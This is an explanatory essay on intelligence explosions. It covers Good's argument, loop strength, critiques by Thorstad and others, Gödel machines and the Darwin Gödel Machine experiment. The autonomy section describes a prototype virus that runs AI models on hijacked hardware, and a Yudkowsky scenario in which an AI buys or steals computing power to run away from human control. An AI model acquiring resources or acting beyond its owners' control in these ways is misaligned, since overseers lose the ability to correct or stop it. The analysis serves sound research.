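# Which capabilities would drive an intelligence explosion, and whether machine autonomy is one of them

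## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it means for a capability to drive one

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-amplifying rise in machine intelligence caused by artificial intelligence (AI) helping to build better AI. A system that is good at designing AI produces a better designer, which produces a better one still, and if the gains come fast enough, machines far surpass human ability. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people. Muehlhauser credits the British mathematician I. J. Good with describing the mechanism in 1959.

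The version that later writers quote is the one that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published six years after that. It takes up only a few sentences and contains five steps:

1. Suppose a machine far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can.
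4. The better machine can do the same again, and so can its successor.
5. An "intelligence explosion" then "unquestionably" follows.

Good never wrote out the repetition in step 4. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an Oxford paper on the mathematics of such feedback, points out that the argument depends on it. But repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, that successor designs one 5 points better still, the next gain is 2.5 points, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain never passes 20 points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" on this ground, since ideas may become harder to find or some scarce input may hold the process back. Good also wrote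 of *designing* machines, and a design needs chips, data, experiments and months of training before it is a machine.

The passage ends by saying that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave out this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Good thus treated obedience as separate from ability, and none of his five steps requires a machine with aims of its own.

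### Three ideas under one name

Much confusion in this field comes from running together recursive self-improvement, self-sustaining acceleration and growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI contributes to the development of better AI, which then contributes more. It need not accelerate or exclude people. Ord uses the term whether humans do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode or soon fizzle out. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), counts even an AI system that generates or selects training data for the next one. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years. For example, researchers have used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that accounts for most of a neural network's computation. Some writers reserve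 the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. One could test for it by freezing a company's headcount and stock of chips and watching whether progress still sped up. Fast progress alone doesn't show it, because the outside inputs have been growing fast too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year over the last decade.

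Growth can accelerate without reaching infinity in finite time, which is a much stronger condition. Mathematicians call the date at which the curve would reach infinity a singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the capability would outgrow every exponential but still be finite on every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity; a model with a singularity is meant to fit a stretch of history and then break down. Genewein and colleagues add that people now say "Singularity" for almost any rapid take-off, including ones whose mathematics contains no singularity.

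Authors use "intelligence explosion" for different items on this list. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, sets no threshold. It would count a single, lasting jump to much faster progress, caused by replacing human researchers with AI, even if progress did not keep accelerating afterwards.

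Whether a scenario counts as an intelligence explosion can depend on which of these definitions is used. If full automation made AI progress ten times faster and the pace then stayed there, a year's worth of advances would take about five weeks. Davidson and colleagues could call that an explosion, and Chan and colleagues probably could too, since five years of progress would fit into six months. Cunningham and colleagues could not call it an explosion or even a self-sustaining acceleration.

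### Loop strength

Economists describe feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that results from a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed. The most important elasticity here is loop strength, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the level of the technology rises by 1%.

To illustrate the threshold, suppose a technology starts at level 1 and its yearly gain at each moment equals its current level raised to the power r, the loop strength. If A is the level, then dA/dt = A^r. The technology initially gains 1 unit a year for every value of r, but the growth rates then diverge.

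| Power (loop strength) | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years | no limit |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | no limit |
| 1.5 | 0.59 years | 0.41 years | 0.29 years | 2 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it, where r is the power. With a power of 0.5 that factor is 1.41, so doublings take longer and longer. With a power of 1 it is 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth. With a power of 1.5 it is 0.71, and because the times shrink by a constant factor, their sum is finite, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

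In this example, progress continues even when the loop strength is below 1. With a power of 0.5, the percentage growth rate falls, but the yearly gain keeps rising (it has doubled by the time the level reaches 4) and the level grows without limit. The three cases are also hard to tell apart at first. After three months the levels are 1.27, 1.28 and 1.31, and no existing measure of AI capability could reliably detect differences that small. After 1.9 years the levels are 3.8, 6.7 and 400.

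Real feedback runs through several links, which Cunningham and colleagues combine by multiplying the elasticities along each path and then adding up the paths. Their baseline model has two paths. One runs directly from the current stock of algorithms to the pace of finding new ones. The other runs through AI, as better algorithms make AI systems more capable and more capable systems find algorithms faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct elasticity is 0.3, that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capability by 1%, and that this speeds up discovery by 0.8%. The total, or loop strength, is 0.3 + (1 × 0.8) = 1.1, just above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. If a task that only people can do halves the last link to 0.4, the total drops to 0.7 and the acceleration ends, even though the AI is as capable as before. Cunningham and colleagues note that the direct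 elasticity alone is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Any link can weaken as the technology advances, so a loop strength above 1 today may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" where AI helps with some algorithms but not others.

Ord shows that growth can accelerate without the level ever becoming infinite. The simple formula is misleading here because its power is fixed, and any power above 1 produces both acceleration and a date at which the level becomes infinite. If the yearly gain instead equals the level times its own logarithm, the level grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. The same holds under a wide range of formulas if each trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time.

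Loop strength also depends on the measuring scale. Ord observes that chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but that the same improvement is exponential when measured as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The loop strength is 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the odds scale. Anyone who claims that AI has crossed the threshold therefore has to say which scale they are using.

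### Drivers, conditions and accelerants

A driver is a capability whose growth makes it grow faster. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate, because more of it produces better AI systems, which are in turn more skilled at AI research. A condition only permits the process or speeds it up. Electricity is a condition because data centres need it to run, but a larger supply does not by itself improve the design of AI systems.

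The worked example makes this distinction precise. Suppose a company doubles its stock of chips once, and that this doubles the yearly gain at every level. With a power of 0.5, the first three doublings now take 0.41, 0.59 and 0.83 years, half as long as before, but each still takes longer than the last. With a power of 1.5, the infinite series of doublings ends after one year instead of two. In both cases the extra chips speed up growth, but the power determines whether successive doublings take more or less time.

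A proposed driver may be necessary, meaning that no explosion could occur without it. It may be sufficient, meaning that an explosion would follow from it even if the numbers of researchers and chips stayed at present levels. Or it may only speed up a process that something else drives. Good argued that a machine better than people at everything would be sufficient, but he did not say that such a machine was necessary. His five steps use only one of the machine's advantages, its skill at designing machines.

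Whether something counts as a driver or a condition can change as AI takes over more work. Chips are an outside input for as long as people design and manufacture them; once AI does so, they are part of the loop. Davidson and colleagues sort the possibilities into three feedback processes:

- **Software.** AI improves training algorithms, data and the techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training. The chief delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model.
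- **Chip design**, which Davidson and colleagues call chip technology. AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so that the same factories turn out better chips. Getting a new technology into the factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials, so that there are more chips. New factories take years.

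They expect AI to automate the three in that order, with the earlier processes still running when the later ones begin. They also think an acceleration is more likely to be sustained if AI automates the slower processes too. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation or war, Davidson and colleagues put the chance at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% for all three. These judgements, made in 2025, rest on historical data about research returns, and the data are thin for software in particular. Even if the software loop is weak, an explosion could still happen more slowly through the other processes.

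### Three kinds of autonomy

Autonomy is among the proposed drivers, and the word covers three different things.

Task autonomy is the length and variety of the work a system completes without human intervention. A coding agent that takes a bug report in the morning and returns a tested repair in the afternoon has a fair amount of it. The AI developer Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues cite this figure as evidence of rapid automation. It is a measure of task autonomy, and people still supervised that work and did or led the other 74%.

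Full-process autonomy is the ability to carry out every step of building a successor without needing a human. For example, a system with this ability could choose the experiments, write the code, prepare the data, train the next model, test it and put it to work on the model after that. A system that could not do one of these steps would lack full-process autonomy, however well it did the others. A system might also have the ability but not be allowed to use it, because a company could keep people in charge of approvals by choice or because the law required it.

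Goal and resource autonomy means choosing one's own aims and obtaining the money, computers and access needed to keep running. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines and then runs those models on the captured hardware. The virus obtains its own computing power but has no evident ability to design a better AI model.

In the reverse case, an automated laboratory builds one improved model after another, on computers its owner pays for, to meet a target its owner set. It has full-process autonomy but no goal or resource autonomy. If its loop strength were above 1, it could produce an explosion while remaining as docile as Good hoped. Whether an intelligence explosion requires autonomy is therefore three questions, one for each kind of autonomy, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

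This has become a practical matter in 2026 because AI companies now use AI for much of their development work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself but appears to be getting stronger.

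## The view that general intelligence is enough

On this view, a machine with enough general intelligence would also be good at designing AI, so an explosion requires no other special capability. Good stated the idea but never explained why each machine should improve on the last by enough to matter. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to fill that gap in *The Singularity*. He broke the argument into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

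He works with three levels of machine. "AI" in his usage is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, a legal ban or lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is much slower than the word "explosion" suggests.

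Chalmers argues that human-level AI will arrive because the brain is a machine that engineers could eventually copy, and because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. His step from there to AI+ depends on an "extendible method", a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't extendible either, because a more faithful copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Machine learning probably is, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the premise that an extendible method will produce human-level AI is easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

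The feedback begins at the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose the first AI+ is, say, 10% more intelligent than its creator, and that this lets it create a system 10% better than anything its creator could have made. That system can then do the same, and so on. The second assumption is an instance of what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that any increase in intelligence brings an equal percentage increase in skill at designing intelligent systems. Without it, the gains could keep shrinking and the series would level off.

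The thesis only has to hold for one type of system and one size of step, over enough generations to reach AI++. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, improvements of 10% per generation would reach it in 49 generations.

At two years a generation, though, that would take 98 years. The growth would be merely exponential, with a loop strength of 1. Chalmers gives a more dramatic example, but it relies on a second process. He imagines that each machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator and also twice as fast, so that two years of design work shrink to one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Nearly all the acceleration in that example comes from the increase in speed. His argument that AI++ would come *soon* after AI+ likewise depends on the extra premise that such machines would run on hardware much faster than a brain.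 With proportionality alone, machines could far surpass people without progress ever speeding up in percentage terms.

### Which ability has to grow

Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that one scale could cover both people and machines. Chalmers responds by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". Let G be any ability that systems can have more or less of. G is self-amplifying if a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. If G is self-amplifying and people can create something with more G than they have, G will explode unless a defeater prevents it. Let H be another ability, one that people care about, such as skill at science. If enough extra G always brings some extra H, then H will explode too.

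One can therefore test any proposed driver by giving a system a little more of the ability and seeing whether it can build another system with a little more still. Chess ability fails because a stronger chess program is no better at writing chess programs. Programming ability, Chalmers's example, might pass. He thinks that many of the abilities that make people care about the subject, such as doing philosophy, creating weapons or being happy, probably don't amplify themselves. They would explode only if they were tied to an ability that does.

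An ability that can be applied to itself doesn't necessarily pass the test. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to critics, Chalmers retells a parody he heard from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. Suppose a superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. Nobody expects one. It's unclear that anyone could train the first superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better might not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The pupils' brains also limit how good they can become. AI designers may escape that limit, since they can change the brain as well as what it learns, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument and its conclusion is false. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much each gain in ability improves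 the next generation.

In the restated argument, general intelligence is only one candidate for G, and the argument gives no reason to favor it over a narrower skill such as AI research. Chalmers even allows that the process could start from a system well below human level, provided that it could improve itself or design better systems, though he thinks it unclear whether such systems exist. General intelligence is therefore sufficient if proportionality holds for it and generations follow one another quickly, but it isn't necessary. A machine that grows in general intelligence also gets better at science and strategy, while an explosion in programming skill might not improve either. Even then, Chalmers points out, a brilliant designer that was poor at science might be able to design something that was good at it.

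### Returns on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned proportionality into a quantitative question. He asked how much an AI's thinking would improve for a given amount of thinking devoted to improving it.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. They doubled that slowly only because a small share of them emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the number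 would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the return on each round and the length of the round.

The threshold here is lower than the one for self-sustaining acceleration. With any fixed k above 1, neutrons grow exponentially, which corresponds to a loop strength of 1 however large k is. Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor for three futures:

- In the "fizzle", k is below 1. Engineers could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million of them would accomplish only slightly more than one.
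- With k a little above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that already grows by reinvesting its discoveries.
- With k far above 1 and short rounds, an AI improves its software and rents more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Its ability runs away from everyone else's.

He favors the third, and his main evidence is human ancestry. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements to intelligence don't seem to have become drastically harder to find. The intelligence of *Homo erectus* also played no part in choosing the next mutations, whereas an AI could use each improvement to search for the next one.

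This is suggestive, but Yudkowsky himself gives two reasons for caution. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, so later gains may have required more selection even if they took a similar amount of time. And evolution almost certainly faced different difficulties from those engineers face. The record also stops at human intelligence, while the argument concerns what happens beyond it. Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows of a reason why the difficulty should rise steeply at exactly that point. That's fair, but the return above human level is still unmeasured.

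He also thinks Good required too much. A machine with von Neumann's ability at computer science, running fast and in many copies, should be able to start an explosion if anything can, even if it is bad at charming people. He guesses that the threshold is significantly lower than that, but well above an optimising compiler. Such a compiler makes other programs run faster, but running it on itself repeatedly doesn't start an explosion.

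Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, recast the question as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets it out as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. In this formula, loop strength is the percentage by which optimisation power rises when intelligence rises by 1%, minus the percentage by which recalcitrance rises. If optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, loop strength is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, loop strength is 0 and the machine gains the same amount of intelligence every year. If recalcitrance instead halves whenever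 intelligence doubles, loop strength is 2 and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time.

Bostrom's best-known model assumes that recalcitrance falls, as in the last case. Thorstad reports that in this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. One can reproduce these figures by assuming that outside designers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and that the system adds its own effort, which equals theirs at first and grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stayed constant instead, the same combined effort would produce growth that approached an ordinary exponential.

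### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He gives five reasons to doubt the growth that is supposed to follow.

He begins with the burden of proof. Growth that keeps accelerating through several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, puts the burden in the same place. If machine design resembles chess, where returns diminish, intelligence might grow at a rate proportional to its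 own logarithm, which is barely faster than a straight line. (Loop strength would then be about 0.43 when intelligence stood at 10 and 0.22 when it stood at 100.)

The burden of proof depends on how much growth is claimed. Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will last until machines exceed people in intelligence roughly as much as people exceed mice. Many people would also call ten years of progress in one year an intelligence explosion, though that is far less growth. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

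His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Economists have measured this decline in many fields, and Thorstad argues that it comes from the problems themselves, so changing who does the research won't remove it. I think the best reply is that the growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't by itself determine how many will be found.

The number and quality of researchers matter too. Suppose that doubling a system's intelligence makes each copy twice as productive and also lets its owner run twice as many copies. Total research effort then rises fourfold, and growth stays exponential even if each further unit of intelligence then takes twice as much effort to gain. Whether real returns follow this pattern is an empirical question.

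The third objection is that bottlenecks limit how much progress can speed up. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink and the rest can't, the algorithm will never run more than ten times faster. Thorstad expects a similar limit on the whole process of improving AI, because mines, factories and power stations won't become thousands of times faster overnight. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent designer, unlike a heap of uranium, looks for ways round an obstacle, but that helps only if there is a way round. The possible speed-up depends on how much of the work can't be made faster. If that share is half rather than a tenth, progress can at most double its pace.

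Physical limits are less of a threat near the human level. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a ceiling but sees little reason to think people are near it. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and send their signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Shortages of money and electricity could limit progress much earlier, but those are bottlenecks rather than physical limits.

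The last of the five reasons is that intelligence does not seem to grow in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent as a result. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

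Those gains are linear on particular scales, and as Ord's chess example showed, a linear gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Better algorithms also produce gains that more hardware does not. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Those ratings imply that the newer program would take about 95% of the points in a match, with a fifth of the computing power. The comparison shows that transistor counts are a poor guide to performance, but it isn't evidence of how well AI improves AI, because people wrote both programs. The scale that matters for an explosion is the ability to produce the next system, which neither transistor counts nor Elo points measure.

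Thorstad's criticism is strongest when he addresses the positive evidence for proportionality. Chalmers supports proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person: a relatively small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. This is a single case from the dawn of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. It also shifts from intelligence to design ability, though some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout would fix this, but the example would then require Turing's computers to have been good designers, and it isn't obvious that they could design anything.

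Bostrom's argument is little stronger. He gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that a system's intelligence would be easy to increase. Three are ordinary improvements: tuning an emulated brain, feeding a system more text and running it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these may well happen but sees no reason why they should lead to superintelligence. He thinks the other two, a single decisive software insight and a switch to general reasoning, only restate the hope they are meant to support. Bostrom also claims that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and he appeals to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If constant effort keeps doubling a system's intelligence, each added unit must take less effort than the last. But chip companies had to expand their research enormously to keep the doublings coming, so the effort wasn't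 constant. Bostrom did present the case as a supposition and add software progress to the hardware trend, but he offered no measurement of the two together.

### Surroundings, small innovations and equals

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that intelligence is always tied to a situation. A brain works with a body, a culture and tools, and much of what a person can do comes from these. He concluded that improving the brain alone would soon stop producing gains.

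Chalmers had already answered similar objections in 2012. He argued that if bodies and culture are crucial, engineers can give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate both. This shows that surroundings are no barrier in principle, but not that they can improve quickly. If a culture has to grow up around each new generation of machines, every cycle of self-improvement would take longer, so Chollet may still have identified a bottleneck. His point doesn't make comparisons of intelligence meaningless, and he later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. Thorstad suggests borrowing this measure.

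In the debate he and Yudkowsky began in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation comes mostly from many small improvements spread across many projects, with few great insights among them. On this view, one clever machine is unlikely to outpace everyone else, because it depends on their discoveries. Yudkowsky replies that this changes if returns are high and fast, because an AI that could fully exploit a discovery within five seconds would have no reason to sell it to a rival. He also concedes that chess programs improved faster once programmers began to share their code, and that this moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view.

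Hanson's argument counts against an explosion inside one machine. It is much weaker against one that spreads across a whole economy, where millions of AI researchers could supply the small improvements. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson himself has forecast a world economy with a doubling time of between a month and a year.

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, has asked whether the ability to build one's equal implies an ability to improve without limit. It doesn't, because a machine that could only produce its equal, as parents do, would leave intelligence at the same level after 49 generations. The best reply is that many equals together can do more than one. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being would be many levels beyond people even if its algorithms were no better than theirs. An explosion also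 doesn't require unlimited improvement, only enough of it. But this reply abandons the original view, because it relies on speed and numbers, which depend on computing power, rather than on general intelligence.

### The premise that carries the weight, and the place of autonomy

The case for general intelligence depends most on proportionality. Chalmers called it "the key issue" in 2012 and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it. Thorstad has since focused on it, and he is right that nobody has shown that it holds over the enormous range AI++ requires. But he hasn't shown that it fails over the first few generations, and a smaller explosion may only require it to hold that long.

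Chalmers doesn't list autonomy as a premise, but goal autonomy comes in through his proviso about defeaters. He assumes that a system able to create a better one will do so if it is sufficiently motivated and circumstances are favourable, and he thinks that missing or contrary motivation is the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. But the motivation could come from an owner who tells the machine to design a successor, provided that it complies. Chalmers does consider AI that carries out set tasks and has no goals of its own, and says that any explosion involving it would be limited. He gives little argument for this limit, which would still allow an explosion without goal autonomy.

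Yudkowsky makes the assumption openly when he asks how fast an agent could improve if it were trying to improve as fast as possible, a question he uses to find the maximum speed. He also believes that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to want more ability, and in his rapid take-off scenario the AI buys or steals computing power. None of this is part of k, which measures the yield from reinvestment regardless of who decides to reinvest. Bostrom's ratio likewise counts design effort whether it comes from people or from the machine.

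Chalmers tacitly assumes full-process autonomy. Good wrote only of designing machines, but Chalmers writes of *creating* them, which includes every other step. A machine that designed superbly but needed people for any of those steps would not satisfy his premise as written. If the premise is loosened to require only that each machine make a proportionate contribution to its successor, the chain of improvements still holds, as long as the people doing the remaining steps can keep up.

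## The view that a system must be able to understand and rewrite itself

Good's argument requires a machine that can design a better machine. On a stricter view, the machine must be able to read its own code, understand it well enough to find the weaknesses, and rewrite the weak parts, including the code that does the rewriting.

Yudkowsky described a system that could understand and rewrite itself in 2001 and called it a "seed AI". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises his idea as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than just its performance on a task. Suppose a translation program adjusts itself every night to correct the day's mistakes. It becomes a better translator, but the routine that makes the adjustments stays the same. A seed AI would also rewrite that routine, so later nights could bring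 larger gains.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, made a similar distinction in 2015. A virus that scrambles its own code to avoid detection modifies itself without getting better at anything. A program that searches for better neural network designs does produce improvements, but it uses a fixed method and its returns diminish. Yampolskiy reserved the term "strong" self-improvement for systems that improve their own ability to improve. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judge that no deployed system has convincingly done this.

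### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, also a computer scientist, proposed the purest version in 2003. His Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, exists only on paper. It carries a formal description of its own code and a measure of success, called utility. While one part of the machine works on ordinary problems, another searches for proofs. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the rule, the machine rewrites its code once the search has proved that the rewrite increases expected utility. It works like this:

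1. The searcher considers a candidate rewrite.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to the new code now will yield more utility than keeping the old code and searching further.
3. If it finds one, the machine installs the new code, which may include a new proof searcher.
4. The new code carries on from there.

The alternative in step 2 includes every rewrite the machine might find later, so the proof already accounts for later improvements. The machine therefore needs no separate mechanism to improve the way it improves itself.

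Proving that a change will help is impractical because the value of most changes depends on facts that no one can derive from the code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives an extra tool for running tests. The tool might help, or it might confuse a model whose training did not prepare it for the tool, and the only way to find out is to try it.

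There are also two mathematical obstacles. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible change to a program whether it is an improvement. Some changes can still be proven to be improvements, such as replacing a sorting routine with one that always gives the same result in fewer steps. But a machine restricted to such changes would miss most of the changes that improve AI systems. The other obstacle is the logician Martin Löb's result that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness. A Gödel machine would therefore have trouble certifying a successor that reasons by the same rules.

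### Self-simulation as a threshold

A system that cannot prove a change will help might still simulate its effects. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that the ability to simulate oneself is a threshold for compounding improvement. They adapt the idea from von Neumann, who thought in the 1940s that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. His self-copying machine contained a description of itself, which it followed as instructions and copied into the new machine.

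The program they construct reads its own source code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and outputs a modified program, which then does the same. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. It states that for any procedure f that turns programs into programs and always finishes, some program e behaves exactly like f(e), its own transformed version.

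They conjecture that, in this formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this architecture. They support the conjecture with two theorems. A program with the architecture can reach any other program through a finite series of rewrites. Conversely, any finite, self-contained program that can direct itself to any rewrite must contain a description of itself and a means of running that description.

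These theorems concern which rewrites are possible, not whether the rewrites help or how long they take. In one supporting lemma, the program goes through every possible addition to its code in order of length. Reaching a particular 100-bit addition would take about 40 trillion years at a billion rewrites a second, because the program would first have to go through all the shorter ones. The second theorem also concerns programs that can rewrite *all* of themselves. A system that could rewrite only nine-tenths of itself might still improve for a long time.

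Zhang, Yuan and Zhang reviewed other researchers' experiments and concluded that language models have partial knowledge of their own abilities, predict their own behaviour weakly and detect their own errors unreliably. The experiments conflict on the central question of whether models have inside knowledge of their own behaviour. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model that had trained on examples of that behaviour, which suggests it has some. In another, covering 21 models, researchers found no such advantage.

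According to the review, attempts at self-improvement also tend to level off after a few rounds. This fits the conjecture, but it fits other explanations equally well. Models that revised their reasoning without outside feedback often made it worse, so they may need a reliable test rather than a better self-model. Training on AI-generated text can also degrade a model, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that this would happen even to a system that understood itself perfectly.

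The claim about real AI would fail if a system with no usable model of its own workings kept producing better successors, without human help and without a plateau. It would be weaker if researchers made models much better at predicting their own behaviour but self-improvement still plateaued just as early. Neither result would be decisive at present, because Zhang, Yuan and Zhang leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual and what the simplest system to cross it would look like. A defender could therefore explain away many results by moving the threshold.

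### Systems that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started it with one coding agent, consisting of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent's descendants accumulate in an archive, and each round adds to it as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
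3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The system favours parents that score well and have few working children. An agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. A childless agent that solves 50% of the tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as a childless one that solves 20%, but only slightly more likely once it has nine children. This rule lets the system return to designs that looked poor at first.

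Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents had learned to edit individual lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the original agent to make all the modifications, the score still reached 39%. So 19 of the 30 points came without improving the agent that made the modifications, and improving it added the other 11. It also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%. Self-rewriting therefore made later rewriting more productive, as the idea of a seed AI predicts.

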